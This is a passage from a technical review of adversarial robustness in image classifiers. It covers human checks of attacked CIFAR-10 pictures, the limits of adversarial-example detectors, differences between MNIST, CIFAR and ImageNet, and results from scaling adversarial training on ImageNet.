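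Other scaling studies also found that size alone brings modest gains. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) reports that larger adversarially trained models did not become proportionately more robust. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that a tenfold increase in parameters lowered the success rate of attacks by about 13 percentage points. But those attacks used random changes, masks and image corruptions, which are much weaker than a search for the worst change within a budget.

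### Do people recognise the attacked pictures?

Under AutoAttack, the network that scored 73.71% mislabelled 2,629 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures. Three members of the research team labelled the attacked versions of these pictures and rated their confidence in each answer as low or high. They then did the same for the unaltered versions. GPT-4, an OpenAI language model that can interpret pictures, also labelled the attacked versions.

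On average, the three people labelled about 1,675 of the attacked pictures correctly, or 64%. GPT-4 managed 1,160, or 44%. Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would also be right about the 7,371 attacked pictures that the network had labelled correctly. This gives an average human accuracy of

$$\frac{7{,}371+1{,}675}{10{,}000} = 90.46\%$$

Every rater's accuracy was at least 21% lower on the attacked pictures than on the originals, and 25% lower on average. The attack had therefore made many pictures harder for people too.

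The team counted an attacked picture as valid if at least two of the four raters labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 pictures were valid and 727 were invalid. In 39% of the invalid pictures, most of the people chose the same wrong class as the network, because the attack had produced a recognisable animal or vehicle of another kind. The rest showed no clear object. Without the invalid pictures, the network's score rises to

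$$\frac{7{,}371}{10{,}000-727} = \frac{7{,}371}{9{,}273} = 79.49\%$$

The same step raises the human estimate to 96.46%. The gap between the network and people stays at about 17 points, so invalid pictures explain some of the network's failures but not most of them.

The 79.49% may still overstate the network's robustness. AutoAttack stops attacking a picture as soon as one attack succeeds, and nobody checked whether a different change within the budget would have fooled the network and left the object recognisable. If such a change exists, the picture should count as a failure rather than be dropped from the test. The network also mislabelled about 632 of the 2,629 pictures without any attack, and some of these may have been hard for people from the start.

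Three raters from one research team are also a very small sample. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) gives some informal support from outside the team. It reports that people at a lecture were shown a short list of classes and pictures that an attack had changed by at most 8/255, and that they agreed with the attacker's target label. Choosing from a short list is easier than naming an object freely, but these changes were supposed to be too small to affect what people see.

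The 90.46% is not a robust accuracy for people, because the attacker had full access to the network but none to the raters' visual systems. Bartoldson and colleagues note that the figure does not show how people would do under a direct attack. An attack designed for a particular person might find changes within the budget that fool that person far more often.

For the same reason, the match between the human figure and the predicted plateau may be a coincidence. The plateau describes an ideal future network, while the human figure depends on pictures made to fool one existing network. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, whom Bartoldson and colleagues cite, found that attacks on robust networks fool people more easily. Attacks on a better network might therefore produce a larger share of invalid pictures.

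A classifier could, in principle, get a perfect score on the CIFAR-10 pictures that Yang and colleagues measured. Each picture differs by at least 54/255 in some value from every picture of another class, so a classifier could keep the original label for every change of up to 8/255. To do so, it would have to disagree with people about some pictures, for example by labeling one "horse" when people clearly see a dog. Bartoldson and colleagues' conclusion that perfect robustness is impossible on this test is therefore too strong.

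Training may already push networks in this direction. Bartoldson and colleagues show a picture of a horse that the usual ten-step training attack turned into something between a horse and a dog. Adversarial training would still teach the network to label the altered image a horse.

### Is the standard budget too easy to detect?

Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues make a different objection to the 8/255 budget in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021). They argue that AutoAttack changes pictures so much at this budget that a simple program can detect nearly all the altered ones, so the attack would rarely work in practice.

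Their detector uses a Fourier transform, which describes a picture as a sum of wave patterns from coarse to fine. Adversarial changes affect the strength of these patterns in characteristic ways. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, learns from examples to tell attacked pictures from unaltered ones.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the detector caught all the attacked pictures. The next table shows the results for ImageNet pictures reduced to three sizes. The false alarms in the last column are derived from the paper's combined detection scores.

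| Picture size in pixels | Attacked pictures missed at 8/255 | Missed at 4/255 | Unaltered pictures flagged at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | 11.0% | 27.3% | about 34% |
| 64 × 64 | 4.3% | 19.3% | about 39% |
| 128 × 128 | 0.7% | 17.0% | about 33% |

The detector missed fewer attacks on larger pictures, so Lorenz and colleagues doubt that CIFAR-10 results carry over to higher resolutions. But it also flagged about a third of the unaltered ImageNet pictures, which would make it useless in most applications. At 4/255, the usual ImageNet budget, it missed about one attack in six even at the largest size. A second version, which also reads the network's internal values, did much better. At 8/255, it missed at most 0.33% of attacks at any of the three sizes, and it flagged no more than about 3% of unaltered pictures.

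*Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a comparison of image classifiers, cites this objection as one reason for using simpler attacks than AutoAttack. Another reason was that AutoAttack reduced nearly all models without special training to below 10% accuracy, which left little to compare.

However, Lorenz and colleagues attacked only networks without adversarial training, so their results don't show how easy it is to detect attacks on the robust networks that RobustBench ranks. Their attacker also did not try to avoid detection. An attacker who knows about the detector can look for a change that fools both the detector and the classifier. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors and concluded that the properties thought to give adversarial examples away are not intrinsic to them. Many of the detectors failed even against an attacker who did not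 know which one was in use.

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that good detection would imply good classification. Suppose a classifier may reject pictures that look suspicious. It is robust on a picture at budget $\epsilon$ if it labels the unaltered picture correctly and, after any allowed change, either gives the right label or rejects the result. Anyone could then build an ordinary classifier, with no option to reject, that is robust at $\epsilon/2$:

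1. Give the altered picture to the detector. If the detector accepts it, return its label.
2. If the detector rejects it, search for a picture within $\epsilon/2$ of it that the detector accepts, and return that picture's label.

An attacker with a budget of $\epsilon/2$ cannot beat this procedure. Every picture in the search lies within $\epsilon$ of the original, and the detector never accepts a wrongly labeled picture within that distance. The search always finds an accepted picture, because the original is within the search range and the detector accepts it. For a large network the search would take far too long to be practical, but the construction needs no additional training data.

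This gives a way to check claims about detectors. A detector with 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 would imply a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255, but the best known result without extra data was about 79%. Tramèr examined 14 published detectors, and 12 implied classifiers far better than any that existed.

The perfect detection rate reported by Lorenz and colleagues also looks doubtful by this test. Their CIFAR-10 network labelled 87% of unaltered pictures correctly, and the detector flagged about 8% of them, which leaves roughly 80% both accepted and correct. If the detector caught every attack at 8/255, the theorem would give a classifier with about 80% robust accuracy at 4/255. That would slightly beat the best known result, without any adversarial training. An adaptive attack would therefore probably evade the detector some of the time.

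Croce and colleagues defend norm-bounded tests on the grounds that robustness to small changes is necessary, though not sufficient. According to RobustBench's website, robust models are also useful outside security. For example, they can be good starting points for training on new tasks, and their decisions can be easier to interpret. Easy detection would not undermine these uses, but the invalid pictures conflict with the usual budgets' assumption that the true label never changes.

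### Pictures on which robust classifiers disagree

Norm-bounded tests cover only images that are close to real pictures. When a picture is changed more than that, a classifier may keep a label that people would drop. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) describes large, clearly visible changes after which a CIFAR-10 model still labelled every picture correctly, while a separate recognition program was right only about 49% of the time. Five people in a pilot study also did worse than the model. Adversarial training did not prevent this.

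It is hard to compare classifiers with people on ordinary pictures when they all give the same labels. In *Controversial stimuli*, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019) therefore searched for pictures that two models confidently label differently. If one model labels a picture as a 3 and the other labels it as a 7, at least one of them must differ from people. The researchers started from random noise and adjusted the pixel values until each model gave the label chosen for it.

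The study compared nine models on MNIST, with 30 people as judges, and seven models on CIFAR-10, with 60. On both datasets, the model that best predicted people's answers had learned what pictures of each class look like, not just how to tell the classes apart. On CIFAR-10, the two adversarially trained models came second overall, but did about as well as the best model on the controversial pictures alone. No model predicted a person's answers as well as other people's answers did. Many of the controversial pictures looked like meaningless noise to people, especially when neither of the two models used to make them had any special training.

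In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) extended the method to ImageNet. They searched among pictures that the ImageNet generator BigGAN can produce, instead of changing pixels directly. This gave object-like pictures that people could usually place in a class. The search did not use gradients, so masked gradients could not affect it.

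The study used four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers, whose accuracy under AutoAttack ranged from 42.2% to 62.3% at an l-infinity budget of 4/255. For each of the six pairs of classifiers, the team searched for pictures that one classifier would assign to one class, such as "lion", and the other to a different class, such as "race car". Eight classes gave 56 ordered pairs, and three pictures for each produced 1,008 pictures in total. Sixty people took part, with ten judging each picture. They chose between the two classes and rated their confidence.

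The table shows how often each prediction matched a person's choice. A random guess would match half the time.

| Prediction | Pictures | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the four classifiers | Made to set it against another classifier | 48.6% to 51.3% |
| Majority of the other nine people | The same pictures | 85.0% to 86.8% |
| Each of the four classifiers | Made with two of the other three | 64.6% to 72.0% |
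| 17 other robust classifiers, on average | All 1,008 | 67.3% |
| Another person, on average | All 1,008 | 81.3% |

In the first row, the four classifiers must average 50% whatever people answer, because each picture sets two of them against each other and every answer agrees with exactly one of the two. The informative result is that no classifier did clearly better than the others. Reznik and colleagues simulated people who shared one classifier's view of the classes, and that classifier matched them 85.5% to 87.9% of the time on its own pictures. No classifier matched real people nearly that often, even on pictures where all ten people agreed.

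The 17 other classifiers provide a fairer estimate of the general gap between classifiers and people, because Reznik and colleagues did not use them to make or choose the pictures. All 17 agreed with people more often than chance, scoring from 60.7% to 73.2%. On average, they scored 14 points below the rate at which two people agreed (95% interval 11.9 to 16.0 points). They agreed with each other only 67.2% of the time, so they did not share a single alternative way of classifying the pictures.

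Among the 17 classifiers, Reznik and colleagues found that agreement with people did not correlate significantly with accuracy under attack, clean accuracy or network size. Seventeen models are too few to rule out a weak relationship, and all were tested with the same l-infinity budget. But adversarial training controls only how a classifier labels pictures very close to its training images, and most of the generated pictures are probably much farther away.

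The ImageNet result is less favourable to adversarial training than the earlier CIFAR-10 result, but the two experiments tested different things. The CIFAR-10 experiment mostly compared adversarially trained models with models that had no such training, and people tended to agree with the robust ones. On ImageNet, all the classifiers were robust. Reznik and colleagues suggest that classifiers that learn what each class looks like might match people better, as they did on the small datasets, but nobody has yet tested this at ImageNet scale.

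## How do small image datasets differ from large ones?

MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet differ in the kind of pixels they contain, image size, the usual perturbation budget, the number of classes, and how similar the classes look. Any of these differences can prevent a result on one dataset from holding on another.

### MNIST's black and white pixels

Most values in an MNIST digit are close to 0 or 1. At the usual l-infinity budget of 0.3, a classifier can undo most of an attacker's changes by rounding every value at 0.5, because only the grey values along the edges of a stroke can be pushed across that threshold. In a photograph, many values lie near any threshold. For example, on a scale of 0 to 255, a value of 126 crosses the midpoint after a change of two steps.

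Mądry and colleagues found that their networks had learned this trick from adversarial training. They inspected two robust MNIST networks that differed only in their random starting values. Both used just 3 of the 32 filters in the first layer, and each of these had a single non-zero weight. Such a filter computes

$$\max(0,\ \alpha x - \beta)$$

for one pixel value $x$ and two constants. If $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.5, every value below 0.5 produces 0, so raising a black value from 0 to 0.3 changes nothing in the rest of the network. Thresholds were not the whole explanation, though. The networks had also become more reluctant to predict certain digits. When Mądry and colleagues built these features into networks by hand and left out adversarial training, PGD fooled the results on every test picture.

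Schmidt and colleagues found that fixed thresholds in the first layer let networks become robust on MNIST with far fewer training images. On CIFAR-10, the same thresholds made no significant difference. The researchers suspect that many of the successful defences on MNIST rely on thresholding.

Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, compared the network of Mądry and colleagues with an ordinary network that simply rounds its input. They ran many attacks and counted a digit as a success only if it survived all of them:

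| Network | Clean accuracy | l-infinity budget of 0.3 | l2 budget of 1.5 | Up to 12 pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.1% | 0% | 8% | 19% |
| Ordinary, with rounded input | 98.5% | 64% | 3% | 38% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 98.8% | 88% | 35% | 0% |

The adversarially trained network and the one that uses rounding have the same median distance to an adversarial example, 0.34. By that measure, Schott and colleagues are right to conclude that the adversarially trained network is not much better than rounding. At a budget of 0.3, however, its accuracy is 24 points higher. Its accuracy drops sharply just beyond the budget it was trained for. *Robust Classification using Robust Feature Augmentation* (2019) reports that a network with both rounding and adversarial training kept 87.13% accuracy at a budget of 0.35, more than twice that of a network with adversarial training alone.

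The l2 results also show how thresholds can mask gradients. Gradient-based l2 attacks left the network of Mądry and colleagues with at least 88% accuracy, but the Boundary Attack, which uses only the labels that a network returns, cut it to 37%. A filter's output is flat below its threshold, so the gradient does not show that pushing a black value past the threshold would help. An l-infinity attacker with a budget of 0.3 may be unable to push it that far, but an l2 attacker can push a few values past the threshold. However, *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) reports that networks with more thresholding filters did not consistently show more masking.

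In their work on the two spheres, Gilmer and colleagues reported an average l2 distance to an error of 5.0 for the adversarially trained network and 1.3 for an ordinary one. With stronger attacks, Schott and colleagues found medians of 1.4 and 1.1. The figure of 5.0 was therefore probably far too high, which weakens a comparison in the earlier work.

Schott and colleagues also built a classifier that learns what each digit looks like and picks the digit that fits best. It kept 80% accuracy at the l2 budget of 1.5, but a preliminary version for CIFAR-10 labelled only 54% of unaltered pictures correctly.

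### Detectors that worked only on MNIST

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* and found that several depended on peculiarities of MNIST. One detector used principal components, because attacked digits had much larger values in the last components, where ordinary digits hardly vary. Carlini and Wagner traced this difference to the border pixels, which are almost always exactly 0 in MNIST. Attacks usually make some of them slightly positive, but an attacker could avoid this by not changing the border. On CIFAR-10, the principal components showed no detectable difference between attacked and unaltered pictures.

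A second detector checked whether the network's internal values for a picture were typical of the class it chose. It caught attacks on MNIST if the attacker did not know about the detector. On CIFAR-10, the attacked picture looked more typical than the original in 80% of cases, so the detector could not work. A third detector was a network trained to recognise attacks. It caught about 98% of them on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 it caught 70% while wrongly flagging 40% of unaltered pictures.

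One detector did better on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. It switched off random parts of the network and checked whether the answer stayed the same, which caught 95% of attacks on CIFAR-10 and 75% on MNIST. Attackers who knew about the detectors evaded all ten. On MNIST, the strongest defences forced these attackers to make changes large enough for people to begin to notice, raising the average l2 size from 2.05 to as much as 3.81. On CIFAR-10, the changes stayed invisible against every detector. Carlini and Wagner therefore advised researchers not to test defences on MNIST alone, and thought harder datasets such as ImageNet might become necessary as defences improved.

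### Converting budgets between picture sizes

An l-infinity budget $\epsilon$ allows an attacker to change all $n$ values of a picture by $\epsilon$, which gives an l2 size of

$$\sqrt{n\,\epsilon^2} = \epsilon\sqrt{n}$$

| Dataset | Values per picture | l-infinity budget | Largest l2 size |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 0.3 | 8.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 8/255 | 1.7 |
| ImageNet, at 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 4/255 | 6.1 |

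An attacker on ImageNet may change each pixel value only half as much as on CIFAR-10, but the Euclidean length of the whole change can be 3.5 times as great. On MNIST, the attacker may change each value almost ten times as much as on CIFAR-10, but the original pixels are easy to restore. The networks of Mądry and colleagues scored 88.50% on MNIST and 44.04% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, but the two tests differ so much that the gap between the scores is little evidence of which dataset is harder.

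Converting an l-infinity budget to l2 gives only the largest l2 change allowed, which does not predict how much accuracy will fall. The MNIST network kept 88% accuracy under an l-infinity budget that allowed l2 changes of up to 8.4, but only 35% under an l2 budget of 1.5. Under the l2 budget, attackers could concentrate the change on a few pixels; under the l-infinity budget, they could not.

*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) suggests increasing the l2 budget in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$ when comparing images of different sizes. This keeps the ratio of the image's l2 norm to the perturbation's the same on average. Going from 32 by 32 to 224 by 224 pixels multiplies $\sqrt{n}$ by seven, so the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5 corresponds to 3.5 on ImageNet.

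By the same rule, an l2 budget of 1 on ImageNet corresponds to about 36/255 on CIFAR-10. At these budgets, LipNeXt certified 55% of the ImageNet pictures it labelled correctly, compared with 86% on CIFAR-10. With a budget of 36/255 on both datasets, the ImageNet figure was 72%, much closer to the 86% on CIFAR-10. The rule is a reasonable convention, but nobody has shown that it matches how noticeable the changes are to people.

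### Does size itself make classifiers vulnerable?

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues argue that larger pictures make ordinary networks more vulnerable because of the way training begins. Suppose that a network computes one weighted sum of $n$ pixel values. Designers usually start with random weights of typical size $1/\sqrt{n}$, so that the sum has about the same size for small and large pictures. An attacker who moves every value by $\epsilon$ in the harmful direction changes the sum by about

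$$n \times \epsilon \times \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}} = \epsilon\sqrt{n}$$

If $n$ is the number of input values, a budget of 8/255 multiplied by $\sqrt{n}$ is 1.7 for a 32 by 32 colour picture and 13.9 for a 256 by 256 one. Goodfellow and colleagues' argument about weighted sums implied that the effect of a perturbation grows in proportion to $n$ itself, because it kept the size of the weights fixed. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that the effect grows in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$ for a wide class of deep networks before training, almost regardless of their design.

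To test whether training could remove the effect, they enlarged CIFAR-10 images to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying pixels, and trained networks with equal numbers of parameters on each size. Clean accuracy did not depend on image size, but after ordinary training, vulnerability still grew with the square root of $n$. Stronger adversarial training weakened this growth and eventually eliminated it. By then clean accuracy had begun to fall, although at the same clean accuracy, large images were no more vulnerable than small ones. The attacks were tiny, about a fifth of one step out of 255, so the results may not hold for attacks of the usual size.

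Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, asked instead what size does to the best possible classifier. For a class that the classifier assigns to at most half of all possible pictures, they proved that the share of its pictures that are mislabelled, or that an attacker with an l2 budget $\epsilon$ can push to another label, is at least

$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\epsilon^2}}{2\pi\epsilon}$$

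Here $U$ is the highest density of the class, on a scale where random static has a density of 1 everywhere. If $U$ is 2 and $\epsilon$ is 1, more than 99.9% of the class is at risk. If $U$ is $10^{100}$, the formula gives no limit until $\epsilon$ reaches about 6. Neighbouring pixels in real pictures are alike, so classes are packed much more densely than static, and the density can rise with the dimension. Larger pictures are therefore not necessarily more at risk, even though a fixed $\epsilon$ shrinks relative to the length of a picture as the dimension grows.

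Enlarged digits show that this can cancel the effect of size completely. Replace each pixel of an MNIST digit with a block of $b$ by $b$ identical pixels. Shafahi and colleagues proved that an l2 budget of $b\epsilon$ on the large digits puts exactly as many pictures at risk, for the best possible classifier, as a budget of $\epsilon$ on the originals. The reason is that each kind of classifier can be turned into the other:

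1. Given a classifier for large digits, enlarge each small digit and pass it on. A change of size $\epsilon$ to the small digit becomes one of size $b\epsilon$.
2. Given a classifier for small digits, average each block of a large digit and pass on the result. Averaging shrinks any change by a factor of at least $b$, so a change of size $b\epsilon$ becomes one of size $\epsilon$ or less.

In the l-infinity norm neither step makes a change larger, so the same argument works with an unchanged budget.

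In their experiments, ordinary networks became far more vulnerable as the digit images got larger. Adversarially trained networks behaved in line with the theorem, withstanding l2 changes about twice as large each time the side of the image doubled, from 28 to 56 to 112 pixels. The theorem is therefore consistent with the work of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues. Ordinary training fails to use the fact that copied pixels carry no new information, but a robust classifier for the larger images exists, and adversarial training gets close to the same robustness at every size.

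Real high-resolution photographs contain detail that enlarged small ones lack. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues merged similar ImageNet classes into 12 classes and trained networks on about 80,000 pictures, both at 256 by 256 pixels and at reduced sizes. With adversarial training, networks trained on the full-size pictures had a much better combination of accuracy and robustness than those trained on the reduced ones.

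Shafahi and colleagues compared digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels (3,136 values) with CIFAR-10 photographs (3,072 values). Both datasets have ten classes. The CIFAR-10 networks were much more vulnerable, with and without adversarial training, which suggests that something other than size makes photographs harder than digits. Shafahi and colleagues attribute the difference to the greater complexity of photographs, which spreads each class out and lowers $U$. They suspect that the limit on every classifier's robustness is lower on CIFAR-10.

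The experiment rules out dimension as the cause of this gap, but it does not confirm the proposed explanation, because nobody measured $U$ and CIFAR-10 is also harder to classify. Concentration of measure seems to explain little at the usual perturbation sizes, given the half-space estimate of nearly 94% for CIFAR-10. The gap between the adversarially trained networks may also be exaggerated. Shafahi and colleagues measured robustness with PGD in the l2 norm, and Schott and colleagues found that such attacks greatly overestimate the robustness of an MNIST network with learned thresholds.

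### More classes, and more similar ones

An attack succeeds as soon as any wrong class scores higher than the right one, so the most similar class matters most. Suppose a picture of an oak scores 2.0 for "oak", 1.8 for "maple" and 0.4 for "truck". An attacker has to close a gap of only 0.2, but would have to close a gap of 1.6 if "maple" were not one of the classes.

*Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training* (2021) describes the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 as 20 groups of five related classes. If a tester scored the same network on the 20 groups instead, an attack that changed its prediction from oak to maple would no longer count as an error, so robust accuracy could not fall.

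CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 differ mainly in their classes, so comparing them largely isolates the effect of the classes. In Bunzel's survey, the average robust model lost 34 percentage points of accuracy under attack on both datasets. On CIFAR-100, this loss was about half of the images the model had labelled correctly before the attack, compared with 39% on CIFAR-10.

The other part of the difference exists before any attack. Bunzel also compared each robust model's clean accuracy with that of an ordinary network of the same or a similar design. On average, the robust models were 7.6 points behind on CIFAR-10 and 17.5 points behind on CIFAR-100. When classes are close together, a network that must keep its label constant around every training picture loses more accuracy. The averages cover different sets of models, 98 for CIFAR-10 and 38 for CIFAR-100, so small differences between them mean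 little.

More classes can also change what a network learns. In *Robustness from Simple Classifiers* (2020), researchers trained networks to recognise one CIFAR-10 class after merging some of the others into a single class. An attack counted only if it moved a picture into or out of the class being recognised, so the test was the same for every network. Across 20 random orders of the classes, reducing the output classes from ten to six helped little, but networks with four or two were significantly more robust. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) found the same trend with ordinary training on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10. So did *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) on MNIST with the training set fixed at 10,000 digits, though it used only a one-step attack.

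Shafahi and colleagues' theory suggests how much the number of classes matters by itself. If $k$ equally large classes divide up all possible pictures of random static, the share at risk is at least

$$1 - k\,\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(1/k) - \sqrt{2\pi}\,\epsilon\right)$$

At an l-infinity budget of 8/255, the minimum is 13% for ten classes, 19% for a hundred and 23% for a thousand. Each tenfold increase in the number of classes raises it by only 4 to 6 percentage points. These figures are for static, but they suggest that similarity between classes could matter more than their number.

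### Images per class and wrong labels

CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training pictures per class, CIFAR-100 has 500 and ImageNet has about 1,300. Having fewer pictures should hurt robust accuracy more than clean accuracy. Schmidt and colleagues trained networks on subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and on each dataset, reaching a given robust accuracy took many more pictures than reaching the same clean accuracy. On SVHN, which has over 600,000 training pictures, clean accuracy levelled off much earlier than robust accuracy.

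Scarcity doesn't seem to explain most of the gap between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, however. If it did, generated pictures should narrow the gap. The table compares WideResNet-70-16 networks under AutoAttack at 8/255, with the CIFAR-100 scores from RobustBench:

| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | 57.1% | 30.0% | 27 points |
| With 50 million generated | 70.7% | 42.7% | 28 points |

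The comparison is imperfect because the CIFAR-100 generator was itself trained on only 500 real images per class, and because training methods improved between the two rows.

The CIFAR-100 leaderboard also gives reason to doubt the CIFAR-10 record. As of April 2026, the network with 42.7% ranked first. Adding MeanSparse to it raised its AutoAttack score to 44.78%, but an attack that approximated the gradient of the MeanSparse step reduced this to 42.25%, slightly below the score without MeanSparse. MeanSparse also produced the CIFAR-10 record, and some or all of that gain may disappear under a similar attack.

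Wrong labels also limit scores. If 5% of test labels are wrong, a classifier that is always right scores at most 95%. The effect is probably small on CIFAR-10. When Zhang and Evans left out the most ambiguous 2% of test images, a network's robust accuracy rose by less than one percentage point. Labels may matter more on ImageNet, where many images show objects of several classes but have only one label.

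## Which findings from small datasets have held on ImageNet?

Researchers rarely repeat a CIFAR-10 experiment step by step on ImageNet, so most of the evidence comes from separate ImageNet studies with their own networks and training sets. Their l-infinity tests usually let an attacker change each pixel value by up to 4/255, half the CIFAR-10 budget. An effect found on CIFAR-10 can therefore appear in the same direction on ImageNet but differ in size.

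### Adversarial training works at scale

Adversarial training has held up under re-testing better than any other kind of defence on CIFAR-10, and it has also held up on ImageNet. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues reduced two ImageNet defences that relied on masked gradients to 0% accuracy. Two years later, Rice and colleagues' adversarially trained ImageNet network kept 37.3% accuracy under projected gradient descent (PGD). By 2023, the best networks kept almost 60% accuracy under AutoAttack.

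In 2024, Wang, Li and colleagues, in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, raised the record from 59.6% to 71.0%. Their method, AdvXL, makes adversarial training cheap enough for a network with a billion parameters and a collection of more than a billion pictures. It has two main stages:

1. Pre-training uses shrunken pictures, 112 by 112 pixels or smaller, and an attack of only one or two steps. Halving the side of a picture cuts the computation to about a quarter.
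2. Fine-tuning uses pictures of 224 by 224 pixels and a three-step attack, but for a much shorter time.

Wang and colleagues tested these shortcuts on ViT-B, a mid-sized vision transformer. Shrinking the images in the first stage lowered its accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack from 54.5% to 52.5%. Also skipping the second stage lowered it to 39.3%.

The billion pictures come from DataComp-1B, a web collection with captions instead of class labels. A text network with fixed parameters turns each caption into a list of numbers. The image network learns to give each picture a list that is similar to its own caption's and different from those of other captions. If $h_i$ is the list for picture $i$ and $t_j$ the list for caption $j$, the loss for that picture is

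$$L_i = -\log \frac{e^{h_i\cdot t_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{h_i\cdot t_j/\tau}}$$

The product $h_i \cdot t_j$ measures similarity, and $\tau$ sets how strongly differences in similarity count. The full loss also matches captions to pictures in the same way. Suppose there are only two captions, $\tau$ is 0.1, and a picture has a similarity of 0.8 to its own caption and 0.6 to the other. The fraction is then 88% and the loss is 0.13. An attack that changes the similarities to 0.65 and 0.75 lowers the fraction to 27% and raises the loss to 1.3. Adversarial training adjusts the image network to reduce the loss under attack.

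The largest network processed 5.12 billion pictures in pre-training, counting repeats, and used each one about four times. Training it took about 12 times as much computation as training the previous record holder. Wang and colleagues estimate that training on full-size pictures with strong attacks throughout would have taken about 250 times as much.

Training on one-step attacks worked better on ImageNet than it had on small datasets, where Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained only on one-step attacks with large budgets had no resistance to attacks of many steps. When Wang and colleagues used one-step attacks in both stages, ViT-B kept 50.6% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 52.5% when the second stage used three steps. Its clean accuracy was 75.0%, two points higher than with three steps. The smaller budget is a likely reason, because a single step can come closer to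 the worst allowed change when the attacker may change less.

### More training data helps, if the network can use it

On CIFAR-10, 50 million generated images helped raise the robust accuracy of one type of large network from 57.1% to 70.7%. Extra images have also helped on ImageNet, although the first large gains came from real ones. Wang and colleagues trained vision transformers of three increasing sizes (ViT-B, ViT-L and ViT-H) on increasingly large collections. These included ImageNet-21K, which has about 13 million images and contains the usual 1,000-class dataset, and LAION-400M, which consists of captioned images from the web.

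| Network | Training pictures | Pictures processed in pre-training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | ImageNet | 256 million | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| ViT-L | ImageNet | 256 million | 74.8% | 54.7% |
| ViT-H | ImageNet | 256 million | 76.5% | 54.9% |
| ViT-L | ImageNet-21K | 256 million | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| ViT-L | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 77.2% | 58.3% |
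| ViT-H | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 79.0% | 60.5% |
| ViT-L | LAION-400M | 2.56 billion | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| ViT-H | DataComp-1B | 5.12 billion | 83.3% | 68.2% |

More varied training images improved robustness even without longer training. When ViT-L processed 256 million images, counting repeats, switching from ImageNet to ImageNet-21K raised its accuracy under attack by 1.4 percentage points. Tripling the length of pre-training then added another 2.2 points.

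Replacing ViT-L with the larger ViT-H added only 0.2 points on ImageNet but 2.2 points on ImageNet-21K. Bartoldson and colleagues had also found that the best network size depends on the amount of training data on CIFAR-10, where an earlier record network was too large for its training set. The two web-scale runs changed both the training images and the training length, and the DataComp-1B run also used a larger network, so it is unclear how much of their gain came from data alone. Wang and colleagues saw no sign that accuracy was levelling off.

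Training on generated images has now made ImageNet networks about as robust as training on images collected from the web did. Earlier attempts had gained little. Wu and colleagues studied the number of generated images, the size of the network and the training strategy together, and in 2025 they reached 71.54% accuracy under AutoAttack. This appears to be the highest ImageNet score published as of late 2026.

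Wu and colleagues' lead of 0.54 points over AdvXL is small enough that AdvXL could be just as robust. If both tests used the usual budget and 5,000 images, the lead amounts to 27 images, and the standard error of each score is about 0.64 points.

The benefit of generated data held on ImageNet, but the simple recipe from CIFAR-10 was not enough. On CIFAR-10, the best generated images had eliminated robust overfitting without a special remedy. On ImageNet, Wu and colleagues found that the loss oscillated during training, which led to robust overfitting, and they developed training strategies to reduce it.

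As in the Tiny-ImageNet experiment, a generator trained on a larger outside collection can pass on information from those real pictures. A high score with generated data therefore does not by itself show that ImageNet's own 1.3 million pictures are enough.

Data made less difference in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, which tested 36 ImageNet classifiers with training sets of 1.2 million to 22 billion pictures. The study measured the attack success rate, the share of correctly labelled pictures that a classifier mislabels after a change. On average, ten times as much data went with a success rate 3.2 points lower. But the classifiers with more data also tended to be larger. A formula that separates the two effects is

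$$\text{success rate (\%)} = 137.67 - 0.46\,\log_{10} D - 12.53\,\log_{10} N$$

where $D$ is the number of training pictures and $N$ the number of parameters. Going from 1.2 million to 22 billion pictures with the same network size lowers the predicted success rate by only 2 points. Without the separation, the prediction would be a fall of 13 points.

The choice of training images seemed to matter more than their number. The most robust model, DINOv2-G, was trained on 142 million carefully selected images and had a success rate of 10.3%. Two models trained on about 155 times as many web images were nearly as robust.

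These results do not contradict AdvXL's, because the 36 classifiers had no adversarial training against small pixel changes, and the attacks on them had no norm limit and did not search for the worst case. The small effect of data on these classifiers is therefore weak evidence about whether more data helps adversarial training.

### The best network design is different

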